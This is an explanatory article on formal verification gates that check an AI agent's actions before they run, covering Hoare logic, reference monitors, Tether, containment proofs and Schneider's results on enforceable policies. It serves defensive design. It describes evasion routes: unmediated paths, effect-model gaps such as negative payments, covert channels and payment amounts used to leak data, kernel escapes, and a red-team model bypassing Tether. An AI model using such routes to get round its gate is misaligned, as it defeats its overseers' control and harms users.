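# Formal verification gates for AI agents: what checking every action before it runs can guarantee, and where unbounded software defeats it

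## What a verification gate is and what its guarantee depends on

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that executes its tool calls. A tool call is a structured message that names an operation and its arguments, such as a payment of 400 dollars to a given account. The software returns the result of each call, and the model then emits the next one. Agents edit code, move money and delete servers, often with nobody watching each step. A formal verification gate sits between the agent and its tools. It automatically checks whether each requested action obeys a specification (a precise statement, in a formal language, of what must hold) and lets the action run only if the check succeeds.

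*Soteria* (2026), a planning system for language-model agents, contains a gate of this sort. Its monitor keeps a trace, which is a list of the calls that have run. When the agent proposes a call, the monitor provisionally adds it to the trace, evaluates every safety specification on the extended trace, and blocks the call if any specification fails. After an approved call runs, the monitor records the result and evaluates the specifications that depend on it. The call has already had its effect by then, so a specification about results can block only later calls.

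The rules are often simple. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives as typical examples a ban on payments above some amount, a list of the tools a task may use, and a requirement that the user confirm any deletion. Oracle describes a design for cloud operations with the rule that nobody may terminate a production machine without an approved change request. An agent told to clean up idle machines might well propose terminating one that runs a live service. The gate turns the proposal into structured facts (type of action, environment, requester, approval status), finds no approval, and denies the action.

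Two more familiar safeguards can also check actions before they run: a person who approves each one, and a classifier, which is a model that scores each one as safe or dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt in each session showed a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. A gate instead evaluates a fixed formula over structured facts, so the same facts always give the same verdict, and nothing the agent writes to justify an action affects the result.

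A verification gate can handle fewer kinds of questions than a classifier can. A classifier can consider whether a request to "clean up old branches" covers deleting them from a shared server, a question no one has a formula for. Such questions are hard for classifiers too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to.

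### A spending limit, worked through

Suppose an agent may pay suppliers up to a total of 500 dollars. Let *s* be the amount spent so far and *a* the amount of the payment it now requests. The specification is that 0 ≤ *s* ≤ 500 at all times. The gate also needs an effect model, a formal description of what an action does to the system. Here, the effect model is that a payment changes *s* to *s* + *a*.

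The standard notation for reasoning about such steps dates from 1969, when Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced what programmers now call the Hoare triple, usually written {P} Q {R}. It means that if the statement P is true before the program Q runs, and Q finishes, then R is true afterwards. P is the precondition and R the postcondition. For an assignment Hoare's rule works backwards: R holds after *s* := *s* + *a* if R held beforehand with *s* + *a* written in place of *s*. Applied to the spending limit, the rule gives

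{0 ≤ *s* + *a* ≤ 500}  *s* := *s* + *a*  {0 ≤ *s* ≤ 500}

The precondition on the left is exactly what the gate has to test before each payment.

A programmer might write only the upper half of that test, *s* + *a* ≤ 500. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver can expose the mistake. It takes a formula about integers, arrays and similar objects and either returns values that make it true or reports that none exist. Here the formula describes a failure in which the limit holds before the payment, the shortened test accepts the payment, and the limit no longer holds afterwards. The solver can return *s* = 0 and *a* = −300, since a negative payment passes the test and pushes the total below zero. With the full test, the solver reports that no such values exist, which rules out this failure for every integer rather than only for the values in a test suite.

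The limit is an invariant P, a statement that is true at the start and preserved by every step. By Hoare's rule for loops, if one pass through the body of a loop preserves P, then P still holds after any number of passes. A session with an agent is a loop in which the agent requests an action, the gate tests it, the tool runs, and the cycle repeats. The proof has to work for any action *a* the agent picks, so it does not depend on how the agent chooses.

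In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) represent the AI as a procedure with an empty body, so Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, must allow for every value the procedure could return. They then prove that the software around the AI emits only permitted effects for all of those values, and they complete the proof for PocketFlow, a small agent framework.

Hoare cautioned that the triple describes the result of Q only if Q finishes, and that his rules can't be used to prove it will. This matters more as actions grow more complicated, because a program with loops may never finish, while a simple action like a payment finishes at once.

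Solvers do not settle every question, and harder ones require finding a proof. A proof assistant is software for writing proofs that a machine can check. In the proof assistant Lean, a small trusted kernel checks untrusted proofs (Freer and Subramanian, 2026, *Lean*). This separates the prover, which searches for a proof, from the checker, which tests whether the proof is valid. The prover can be a mathematician, a solver or a misaligned language model, because an invalid proof fails the check regardless of what produced it.

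The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones and recommends checking suspect proofs with several independently written kernels. It also warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one somebody intended.

A gate is sound if it never accepts an action that breaks the specification, and complete if it accepts every action that respects it. The test derived above is both. A gate that refused all payments over 100 dollars, as well as any that broke the limit, would be sound but incomplete, because it would reject a payment of 200 that stayed within the limit. A gate that refused only single payments over 500 would be complete but unsound, because it would accept two payments of 400 in a row, which the specification forbids. Security requires soundness, but a gate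 that rejects every action is also sound, so whether anyone will want to use a gate depends on its completeness.

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. For the spending limit, this includes the rule, the stored value of *s*, the effect model, the gate's code, the compiler, and the machine underneath. Moon and Varshney list the policy, the definitions that link the abstract model to the running system, the assumption that every real effect appears as an event in the model, Dafny's verifier and compiler, and a small piece of connecting code. They do not include the AI model or its prompts, training, or strategy.

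### From the reference monitor to guaranteed safe AI

Gates are half a century older than language-model agents. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) considered the threat of a malicious user with legitimate access, who may run any program on the machine and writes one to seize control of it. Barriers around the system don't stop someone who is already inside. Anderson also did not think that hired attackers, then called tiger teams, could show that a system was secure. No known team had yet failed to break in, and if one did fail, the system's security would still be unknown.

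Anderson proposed the reference monitor. Each time a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the user may do. Anderson required it to be tamper-proof, to run on every access, and to be small enough that people can be sure their analysis and tests of it are complete.

The Honeywell 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system failed all of these requirements. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own memory, but when the program needed input or output, the operating system acted on its behalf with that check mostly suspended. The operating system could not serve as the monitor itself, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and attackers had already broken it several times. Anderson left user authentication, physical security, communications and faulty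 hardware to defences other than the monitor. An AI agent with valid credentials and permission to run commands is in the same position as Anderson's malicious user.

A reference monitor checks each access as it happens. In the 1990s the Java platform moved some of these checks to before the program runs. Its virtual machine inspects the compiled instructions, called bytecode, and rejects code that could, for example, treat an ordinary number as a memory reference. Code that passes needs no further checks of that kind while it runs. Proof-carrying code, from the same decade, went further by requiring a program's supplier to attach a proof for the recipient to check.

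In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed controlling advanced AI by the same means. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem, and that checking a proof takes little work, citing a 300-line Python checker for the proof language Metamath. An untrusted AI may therefore write both the program and its proof, but not the checker. DNA synthesisers, drones and data-centre chips would not operate without a valid proof that the requested operation meets its specification, so an attempt to build and release a virus would be blocked at every stage.

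They also claim that this is the only path to guaranteed control. They argue that because a computer has finitely many states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful enough adversary may find that way. This argument does not fully support their claim. The shortest proof may be too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one does not show that the system is unsafe. And if the specification is stricter than necessary, a violation of it may harm nobody.

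The larger difficulty is obtaining the specifications, which Tegmark and Omohundro leave to humans with AI assistance. They sensibly start with examples that are fairly easy to state formally, such as the requirement that nobody gains access to a computer without valid credentials. But nobody knows how to write "do not help terrorists spread a virus" as a condition on a program's output.

A year later, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) set out a more general scheme with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the AI, or its output, satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee holds even if nobody can interpret the AI's inner workings. The scheme needs a world model because harm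 is an effect on the world, and without a model the verifier can check only how the AI's outputs relate to its inputs.

Dalrymple and colleagues claim less certainty than Tegmark and Omohundro. They allow the verifier to bound the probability of harm when it cannot produce a proof, and they account for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, this lower bound is about 37%.

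### The argument in five premises

The case for verification gates, from Anderson's monitor to guaranteed safe AI, comes down to one argument.

1. Every effect the agent can have on the outside passes through the gate. This condition, complete mediation, is Anderson's demand that the monitor run on every access. If the agent can also open the bank's website in a browser, the spending limit guards one door of two.

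2. The harm to be prevented is a property that a gate can enforce. Moon and Varshney restrict their theorem to properties of actions, their arguments and the state of the system. Unauthorised transfers and deleted files fit this description. Truthfulness does not.

3. The gate reaches a correct verdict in time. For a payment this takes an addition and two comparisons. When the action is itself a program with loops and arbitrary inputs, no method gives the right verdict in every case.

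4. The effect model is true of the world. Suppose the agent has spent 400 dollars and requests a payment of −300. The gate derived above accepts it, because the recorded total falls to 100 and stays within the limit. If the bank ignores negative payments, the agent can now send another 400 and has really spent 800. Every proof about the gate remains valid.

5. The specification expresses what its writers meant. A limit of 500 dollars permits a payment of 500 dollars to a swindler. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, call specification the bottleneck of the field. On one benchmark, language models that translated plain English into a formal planning language got the meaning right only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time.

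If all five conditions hold, the harm does not occur, whatever the agent's design or goals. This follows from the same reasoning as the loop argument. The system starts in an acceptable state, only actions that pass through the gate can change it, and the gate accepts only actions that keep it acceptable. The gate does not need to distinguish between the reasons Anthropic lists for why an agent might do something dangerous: too much zeal, an honest mistake, instructions planted by an attacker, or goals of its own.

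These premises are still hard to meet. Dantas and colleagues found no approach that combined soundness, completeness, scalability, specifications faithful to their intended meaning, and an agent that remains useful. A false premise leaves a way past the gate, and an agent that finds it can use it every time, so the guarantee can fail in far more than a few per cent of cases.

Even when every premise is true, the conclusion is about the agent's actions, not the reasoning behind them. Oracle says that checking plans against policies does not prove the AI model correct. *VReAct* (2026), a design that places simple deterministic checks between the stages of an agent's work, states more generally that a check passes any error its rule does not cover. An agent behind the spending gate can misunderstand its task, deceive its user and buy the wrong goods, as long as it spends less than 500 dollars.

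Blocking unsafe actions does not ensure that an agent finds a safe way to complete its task. Dantas and colleagues discuss a study of agents handling customer transactions in which enforcement blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

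## Making every effect pass through the gate

Complete mediation, the first of the five premises, requires the gate to check every attempt, including repeats, as *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) stresses. If a gate approved one payment of 100 dollars and reused that verdict for identical payments, the agent could spend any sum 100 dollars at a time. Complete mediation also requires that the agent have no way to act except through the gate. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) relies on isolation for this.

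A proof about the gate's code can't rule out routes around the gate, because those routes would lie outside that code. Whoever deploys the gate has to close them, and *Stop Means Stop* (2026) compares ways of doing so in agent frameworks, the software that runs an agent's loop. The easiest relies on programmers to send every tool call through the one function where the framework invokes tools. A linter, which scans source code for mistakes, can flag calls that bypass this function, but it misses calls that the program assembles while running and calls inside third-party libraries. The strongest option is to have the operating system enforce the route by giving tool processes a network on which the gate's machine is the only reachable address. A call that a programmer forgot to send through the gate then fails.

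*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) puts the barrier at the destination instead. Cloud resources reject any change made without the credentials of the broker, which is the gate. If a bank worked this way, the agent could open the bank's website but would have no password the bank accepts.

Builders can be wrong about how many paths an agent has into their own system. The first version of *Governed MCP* (2026), a paper on a gate inside an operating-system kernel, claimed that the gate covered all 123 paths. The author later rebuilt the test that lists the paths and withdrew the claim, because the new test listed 59 paths and the gate covered 43 of them. Six system-call paths still had no check and were left for a later release.

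### How much one action reveals

A gate can evaluate an action only from the description it receives, which depends on where the gate sits in the system. For a 40-dollar payment to a supplier, a gate at the level of tool calls receives the operation, the amount and the payee, and the effect model fits on one line.

The gate can also sit one level down, at system calls, the requests by which a program asks the operating system's kernel to open a file, send data or start another program. At this level, the same payment is a request to send some bytes, probably encrypted, to a network address, so the amount is no longer visible. But the gate covers programs written in any language, since ordinary programs need system calls to open files or connect to a network. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts each system call before the kernel executes it, so it can block a malicious file access inside a tool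 while the rest of the tool keeps running. Its checking is only partly formal, because a language model decides on requests that AgentBouncer's fixed profile does not cover.

The level below system calls is the single processor instruction. Hardware can check that each instruction stays within the program's own memory, as the register in Anderson's Honeywell did, but files and payments do not exist at this level.

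A gate can also check a whole plan before the agent starts. If the third payment would break the spending limit, the gate can reject the plan before any payment is made. But later steps often depend on results that aren't known yet, such as the amount on an invoice the agent hasn't opened. The gate must then either prove the plan safe for every possible amount or check again when the agent makes the call.

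A call to a tool that runs shell commands looks like a typed tool call, but its argument is a program. *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a one-line script that a language model wrote to clean up the directory containing it. The script works out the directory's name as it runs. When a user starts it from certain places, that step fails and leaves the name empty, and the script deletes every file the user has permission to delete. The command's text is the same whether or not this happens, so a gate that receives only the text cannot tell the safe run from the destructive one.

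### Containment verification

When the actions are few and typed, the proof can cover the whole path from the agent's request to the effect. Moon and Varshney do this for an agent framework, which they call the containment layer. In their proof, the AI's choice is an arbitrary value ("havoc" in verification languages) of a type named Action, which lists every kind of action the framework offers. The proof therefore has to cover each kind, with any arguments and in any order.

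Moon and Varshney describe the framework as a machine that moves between states. It receives an action, emits a boundary event, and enters a new state. A boundary event represents an operation the framework performs outside itself, such as reading a file. When the framework refuses an action, it emits an event with no effect. The policy is a condition on the old state, the action, the event and the new state, so it constrains what the framework does as well as what it writes in its log.

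They use two such machines. One is an abstract model, simple enough for a person to judge. The other describes the code in detail. Write *S* and *E* for the model's states and events, *s* and *e* for the code's, and Π and π for the two policies. The code refines the model if there is a correspondence between their states, and another between their events, such that:

1. The two starting states correspond.
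2. Suppose *S* and *s* correspond, and on action *a* the code moves from *s* to *s*′ and emits *e*. Then on the same action the model can move from *S* to some *S*′ and emit some *E*, where *S*′ corresponds to *s*′ and *E* to *e*.
3. For every such pair of steps, if Π(*S*, *a*, *E*, *S*′) holds, then π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) holds.

The spending limit shows what these conditions catch. Suppose the model keeps a total in dollars and the code keeps a list of payments in cents. Their states correspond when the list adds up to 100 times the total. On the action "pay 40", the model adds 40 and emits "paid 40", while the code appends 4,000 to its list and orders the bank to transfer 4,000 cents. If a programmer mistakenly multiplied by 1,000 instead of 100, the code would order a transfer of 40,000 cents, which corresponds to "paid 400". The model can't emit that event on the action "pay 40", so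 condition 2 fails and the proof fails with it.

By the soundness theorem, if the model obeys Π on every possible sequence of actions and the code refines the model, then the code obeys π at every step, no matter what chooses the actions.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. In any run of the code, the starting states of the code and the model correspond by condition 1. If the states correspond after *i* steps, then by condition 2 the model can match the code's next step with a step on the same action, and the resulting states also correspond. Repeating this gives a run of the model with exactly the actions that the AI chose. The model obeys Π on every sequence of actions, including this one, so by condition 3 the code obeys Π too.

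The version of PocketFlow in the proof offers four kinds of action. The policy lets the agent read only files inside its workspace, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a fixed number of steps. Moon and Varshney had Claude models write the specifications and proofs, which Dafny then checked. In four runs on two workflows, Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through a workflow. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens.

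In some runs, the model that wrote the safety property could not read the framework's code, because a property copied from the code would be true whatever the code did. In one of the runs without this restriction, the model wrote a property that required every entry in a list of tool calls to be on the approved list. The workflow recorded its document reads elsewhere, so the list stayed empty in the formal model and the property was trivially true. Dafny accepted the property, and so did three automated tests of specification quality. The proof was valid, but it did not establish any limit on which documents the agent could read.

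The theorem is about modelled events. To apply it to real effects, Moon and Varshney assume effect exclusivity, their version of complete mediation. Under this assumption, every external effect available to the agent passes through the typed interface and appears in the model as an event. A kernel bug or a direct Python call that bypasses the interface breaks the assumption. The model also leaves out concurrency and timing.

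If the interface included a shell, the theorem would still be true but would guarantee almost nothing. Dafny could still prove that the agent calls only approved tools, including the shell, but the boundary event would record only the string the agent ran, not which files that string deletes. Moon and Varshney accept that the strength of the guarantee depends on how narrow an interface the framework's author chooses, and they leave open whether the method scales to frameworks with dozens of kinds of action.

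### Running a command before deciding on it

Coding agents need a shell. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) has the gate run each command in a disposable environment and observe what it does before deciding whether to apply its effects to the real system.

In their running example, the agent uploads a harmless status report to api.github.com, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and then repeats the upload command word for word. The gate should allow the first upload and refuse the second.

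Tether runs each command on top of a temporary layer of the file system. The command can read the real files, but whatever it writes stays in the layer. A tracer records its system calls, and a proxy holds its outgoing network requests. Tether uses these records to infer a sequence of abstract actions. There are 11 kinds of action, including read, copy, delete and upload. A monitor written in Lean checks the sequence against the policy. If the policy allows every action, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards the layer. The monitor also keeps a label on every file and passes labels along when data moves, which is called information-flow tracking. In the example, the copy gives the report the inventory's "sensitive" label, and the monitor denies the second upload.

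System calls show that a program read one file and then wrote another, but in general no method can determine from the calls alone whether what it wrote depended on what it read. Tether therefore treats the second file as a copy of the first. This avoids missed flows but causes false alarms. For example, if an agent searches the whole disk for a word, the search opens secret files too, and Tether blocks later actions as though the agent had read them.

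*Kairos* (2026), which uses a similar design, argues that a monitor forced to allow or refuse at once must either block legitimate work or let attacks through, because it often lacks the information to decide. But holding effects back has limits too, because only local changes can be undone, as *Cordon* (2026) points out. A system can delay a message to the outside, but once the message is sent, the system can only compensate for its effects. Many programs wait for a reply before they continue, so Tether has to judge their network requests by what the command has done so far. It can't recall a request if the rest of the command turns out to be malicious.

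Sistla and colleagues proved theorems about sequences of abstract actions. Some hold for every policy in Tether's language. For example, adding a permissive rule never overturns a denial. For the 24-rule policy used in their experiments, they also proved seven invariants that hold over sequences of any length. One is that data labelled secret never reaches a host outside the local network. They used a language model to find the proofs and Lean to check them.

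Sistla and colleagues did not prove that Tether infers the right abstract actions from the system calls, and everything else depends on this step. Linux offers many ways to copy a file. If Tether misses one, the label does not follow the data, and the monitor approves the upload even though every Lean proof is still valid. To look for such gaps, they generated chains of file operations, carried out each chain using randomly chosen methods, and compared the monitor's decision with the correct one. They also had a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, try to bypass the gate on ten tasks, with up to 15 rounds for each. Its success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of Tether as they fixed the flaws it found, including a failure to track hard links (second names for the same file). This is useful evidence, but Anderson thought evidence of this kind could not show that a system is secure.

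On recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). Sistla and colleagues tested Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier-based safeguard, on the same runs. It caught 91.6% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. When they gave it Tether's policy, it wrongly blocked only 3.5% of the harmless runs but caught fewer attacks (89.2%). It did not detect attacks hidden inside scripts in either setup.

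The comparison favours Tether in two ways. The 344 attacks include only runs in which Tether could trace and model every action. Sistla and colleagues also refined their policy on traces from the benchmarks until it stopped blocking too much harmless work, so new tasks would probably produce more false alarms. Even a 4.7% false-alarm rate is high when attacks are rare. If one run in a thousand is an attack, a user will see about 47 false alarms for each attack.

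No gate of this kind can catch every attack. An agent that may edit a program can put a malicious change into it, and the system calls will look like those of an honest edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that catching the attacks in 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs requires something that can read and understand content, such as a language model. Tether does not yet model what background processes and databases do, but it can detect that a command uses them. A stricter policy that forbids both intercepts a further 36.3% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 71.5% of LinuxArena runs, but it would also stop an honest agent whose task needs a database.

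Tether's file-system layer builds on Try, which Lamprou and colleagues designed for accidents like the clean-up script. They explicitly exclude complete mediation against programs trying to escape. Tether adds the tracer and the proxy and uses all three against an adversary, so its trusted base is large. It includes the Linux kernel, the tracer, the file-system layer, the proxy, the inference of abstract actions and Lean itself.

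### Confinement and covert channels

A program can also send out information without performing any action that a policy would forbid. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program, the service, on confidential data. The customer can already prevent the service from reading or changing anything else, but the service might still pass the confidential data to the service's owner. If the service does its job badly, the customer at least has the wrong results as evidence, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign.

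Lampson sorted the leaks he could think of into three groups. Storage channels use anything the service can write and an outsider can read, such as a temporary file. Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill, which the owner must see and whose amount can encode data. Covert channels are not meant for communication. For instance, the service can alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use while another program measures how fast the machine responds. The signal is noisy, but with a suitable code any measurable effect can transmit data reliably.

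A service can leak data without writing anything, because whether a file is open can act as storage. Some systems do not let one program write a file while another has it open for reading. The service can open a file for reading to signal 1 and close it to signal 0, and an outsider can read the signal by trying to open the same file for writing. With two more files to keep time, the two programs can exchange a stream of bits.

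Lampson proposed several rules for confinement. The service must keep no memory between calls, or it could collect one customer's data and hand it to the service's owner on a later call. An AI agent that keeps notes from one user's session to the next breaks this rule. Total isolation, under which the service calls no other program, would stop the leaks but is impractical, since even requests to the operating system can carry signals. Lampson therefore let the service call trusted programs, and required that any untrusted program it calls be confined too. He also added masking, meaning that the customer determines everything the service puts into legitimate and covert channels. The operating system must enforce the customer's choice, if necessary by slowing the service down.

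The spending gate has a legitimate channel of this sort. An agent that may pay any amount from 1 cent to 500 dollars has 50,000 amounts to choose from, so with a single payment it can send the payee about 15 bits of whatever it has read. Every such payment obeys the limit. To mask the channel, the user would fix the amount in advance, as in a purchase order, and the gate would reject any other amount.

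Refusals also leak information when the gate's verdict depends on data that the agent may not read, because the agent learns something about that data from each one. *Causality Laundering* (2026) calls this "denial-feedback leakage". Hiding refusals is hardly practical, because an agent that doesn't know its action was refused will carry on as if it had worked.

A proof that the gate's code is correct does not remove these channels. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes a covert channel as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. Lampson thought an operating system had a finite number of channels but that there was probably no rigorous way to find them all. Because enforcement can take a lot of resources, he suggested that a customer who can tolerate some leakage might limit how fast the covert channels can carry data. How much this helps depends on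 the size of the secret. At one bit per second, a 128-bit encryption key leaks in about two minutes, while 100 gigabytes of model weights would take about 25,000 years.

Covert channels matter far more for keeping secrets than for preventing unauthorised payments or file deletions. A signal in the machine's response time cannot move money unless someone outside receives it and can act on it. A gate can therefore prevent unauthorised transfers even on a machine with many covert channels, but it cannot guarantee that a password on that machine stays secret.

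### Beneath the gate

A fault in the language runtime, kernel or hardware under the gate can give the agent a route that the gate's proof does not cover. *Governed MCP* cites bugs found between 2021 and 2023 that made the compiler in Wasmtime, a program that confines untrusted code, translate code incorrectly. In April 2026 security researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a flaw that had been in the Linux kernel for nearly a decade and let an ordinary program gain full control of the machine. A program with that control could rewrite a gate running on the same machine.

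Moon and Varshney recommend running the verified framework inside a sandbox such as Docker or Firecracker, which restricts what the whole process can reach. Nobody has proved these sandboxes correct, and they too depend on the layers below them. They still help because they fail for different reasons than the framework does. An agent that gets around the framework still has to break out of the sandbox, and if the sandbox has a hole, the agent must first get the framework to do something that reaches it.

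An agent with a shell can reach such a hole much more easily than one that can only request payments and file reads, because the shell lets it run its own code against the kernel. Tether reduces this risk somewhat by blocking certain fast interfaces that let programs move data without making the system calls it traces, but kernel exploits and sandbox escapes remain outside its scope.

Running the gate on a separate machine removes part of this dependence. If the gate's credentials are also kept there, and the bank or cloud service accepts no other credentials, an agent that takes over its own machine completely still has to go through the gate for every payment.

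## Which properties a gate can enforce

Even a gate that every action must pass through can base its decisions only on the actions the agent has requested so far, not on those that will follow. It can enforce "never mail a confidential file outside the company", but not "answer every customer eventually". Premise 2 of the argument for gates, that a gate can prevent the harm, therefore depends on what kind of rule would exclude the harm.

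### Safety and liveness

A run is the sequence of actions an agent performs, which may be finite or go on forever. A property is a test that each run passes or fails independently of other runs. A run that fails a safety property does so at a definite point, and nothing that follows can repair it. For example, if a file must never leave the company, the run fails as soon as the agent sends the file out. A liveness property can always be satisfied by some continuation, whatever has happened so far. If the agent must eventually answer a customer, it may still do so after ignoring them for a thousand steps, so no finite record shows that it broke the rule.

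Many requirements combine safety and liveness. For example, "refund the customer exactly once" means that the customer never gets a second refund, which is a safety property, and eventually gets a first one, which is a liveness property. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved in the 1980s that every property of single runs can be split into a safety part and a liveness part.

Schneider (2000) proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* that a mechanism that only watches a run, and stops it when the next step would break the policy, can enforce only safety properties. The mechanism observes a single run, so the policy must be a test on individual runs. It also can't know the future. If a run breaks the policy but a later action could repair the violation, the mechanism must still stop the run, because it might end before the repair. This also blocks runs that would have gone on to satisfy the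 policy, so the mechanism can enforce a policy exactly only if violations can never be repaired. And since it must act after finitely many steps, every run that breaks the policy must do so at some finite point. A policy that meets these conditions is a safety property.

Schneider's mechanism ends the run, but most gates refuse one action and let the agent try another. Schneider also considered gates that let the agent continue, and this variant does not enlarge the set of enforceable policies.

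In one of Schneider's examples, a seller who has taken a customer's money may take no action except to deliver the service. A monitor can enforce this rule, but the seller can comply by doing nothing. The rule that delivery always follows payment is not a safety property, so a monitor can't enforce it.

The theorem does not imply that a gate can enforce every safety property. Some concern events that the gate can't stop, and others need a test that no program can compute.

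Schneider describes enforceable policies with security automata. A security automaton has a set of states, a starting state, and a rule that gives the next state for each requested action. If the rule gives no next state, the monitor stops the run. The automaton for "send nothing after reading a file" has two states:

| Current state | Agent requests a file read | Agent requests a send | Agent requests anything else |
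|---|---|---|---|
| No file read yet (start) | Allow, go to "file read" | Allow, stay | Allow, stay |
| File read | Allow, stay | Stop the run | Allow, stay |

The table works only if its column headings cover every relevant action. Schneider points out that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them deep inside it, and the automaton has to treat every one as a send. For a coding agent, pushing code to a shared repository counts as a send.

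### What a gate has to remember

This automaton needs one bit of memory. A gate with no memory has to check each action separately, so it cannot enforce some very simple rules. Suppose an agent may spend 100 dollars a day and requests payments of 40, 35 and 30 dollars. A memoryless gate would allow all three because each is under 100 dollars, but a gate that keeps a running total would block the third, which brings the sum to 105.

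| Payment requested | Total approved before | Total if approved | Gate without memory | Gate with a running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 40 | Allow | Allow |
| 35 | 40 | 75 | Allow | Allow |
| 30 | 75 | 105 | Allow | Refuse |

Lowering the limit on single payments would not help, because the agent can repeat any payment that a memoryless gate accepts until the total exceeds 100. A memoryless gate can guarantee that the total stays within 100 only by refusing every payment.

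Like the gate for the 500-dollar limit, this one stores the total *s* approved so far and tests each payment against it. It also has to store the date *d*. When the first request of a new day arrives, the gate updates *d* and sets *s* to 0 before it tests the payment. After refusing the 30-dollar payment above, it would still accept one of 25 dollars.

The gate must update *s* when it approves a payment, not when the bank confirms it. Otherwise, if the agent has spent 40 dollars and requests for 35 and 30 arrive together, the gate would check both against a total of 40 and approve them, bringing the total to 105. For the same reason, two agents that share a budget need a shared total, and so do two tools that spend the same money, such as bank transfers and gift cards.

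A gate also needs memory to enforce rules about data. Tether could distinguish two identical upload commands only because it had kept labels on the files. Some safety properties need memory that grows without limit as the run goes on. Schneider expected practical policies to need only a modest amount. That is true of a spending limit, but a gate like Tether has to store a label for every file.

### Holding actions back and adding new ones

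*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) investigates how much more a monitor can enforce if it can change the stream of actions as well as cut it off. An edit automaton can suppress single actions and insert new ones. The paper requires that the output obey the policy, and that a run that already obeyed the policy keep its meaning.

How much editing helps depends on whether the monitor may delay actions. Ligatti and colleagues proved that if an edit automaton must pass on each action of an acceptable run before it considers the next, and any sequence of actions might occur, it can enforce all safety properties and no others. The reason is close to Schneider's. If a forbidden beginning could still continue into an acceptable run, the monitor would have to alter that beginning in case the run ended there, so it could not pass on the acceptable run unaltered.

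If the monitor may delay actions, an edit automaton can enforce any property of finite runs that a program can test for. It withholds actions until the run so far obeys the policy, then releases them all at once. Ligatti and colleagues illustrate this with a market in which anyone who takes apples must pay for them. When a customer tries to take three apples, the automaton withholds the action. If the customer then pays for three apples, it releases both actions together. Otherwise, the apples are never taken.

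An AI agent often can't work with such delays, because it needs the result of one call to choose the next. Ligatti and colleagues consider the version without delay the right standard for interactive programs. A gate can withhold an outgoing email, or changes to local files as Tether does, but not a database query whose answer the agent is waiting for. Delay also doesn't help enforce "answer every customer", because the customers have already asked and withholding the agent's actions only makes them wait longer.

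A gate can insert a missing action when that action is simple. If an agent's session ends while a cloud machine it rented is still running, the gate can send the shutdown command itself. But it can't supply a password it doesn't have or write a good answer to a customer's question.

Schneider's theorem does not cover tools that analyse a program before it runs, since they can examine every run the program could produce. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design, makes such analysis possible for agents. It defends against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in data that the agent reads. Using only the user's request, a language model writes the whole plan as a program in restricted Python, which an interpreter then executes.

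Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, translate this plan into a finite-state machine. A model checker, which examines every path through such a machine, then tests it against formulas in temporal logic. One of their formulas, for an agent that handles security alerts, is

**AG**(create ticket ⇒ **AF**(resolve ticket or escalate ticket))

**AG** means "at every point on every path" and **AF** means "eventually, on every path". The formula requires that whenever the plan creates a ticket, it later resolves or escalates one. This is a liveness property, which a monitor that watches one call at a time could not enforce. The translation doesn't count loop iterations, so each loop in the machine may continue or exit freely. This covers everything the real loop could do, but it also causes the checker to reject some safe plans.

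Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for this agent and one unsafe plan for each. The model checker caught all seven plans. A simplified version of CaMeL's own checks, which consider one call at a time, caught only the plan that passed an untrusted network address to a blocking tool. Nikolaou and colleagues expected this gap because they had designed the rules to go beyond single calls. The model checker also verifies only the plan, so it can establish that the plan contains a call to resolve the ticket, but not that the call succeeds or that anyone has dealt with the attack.

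### Why secrecy concerns sets of runs

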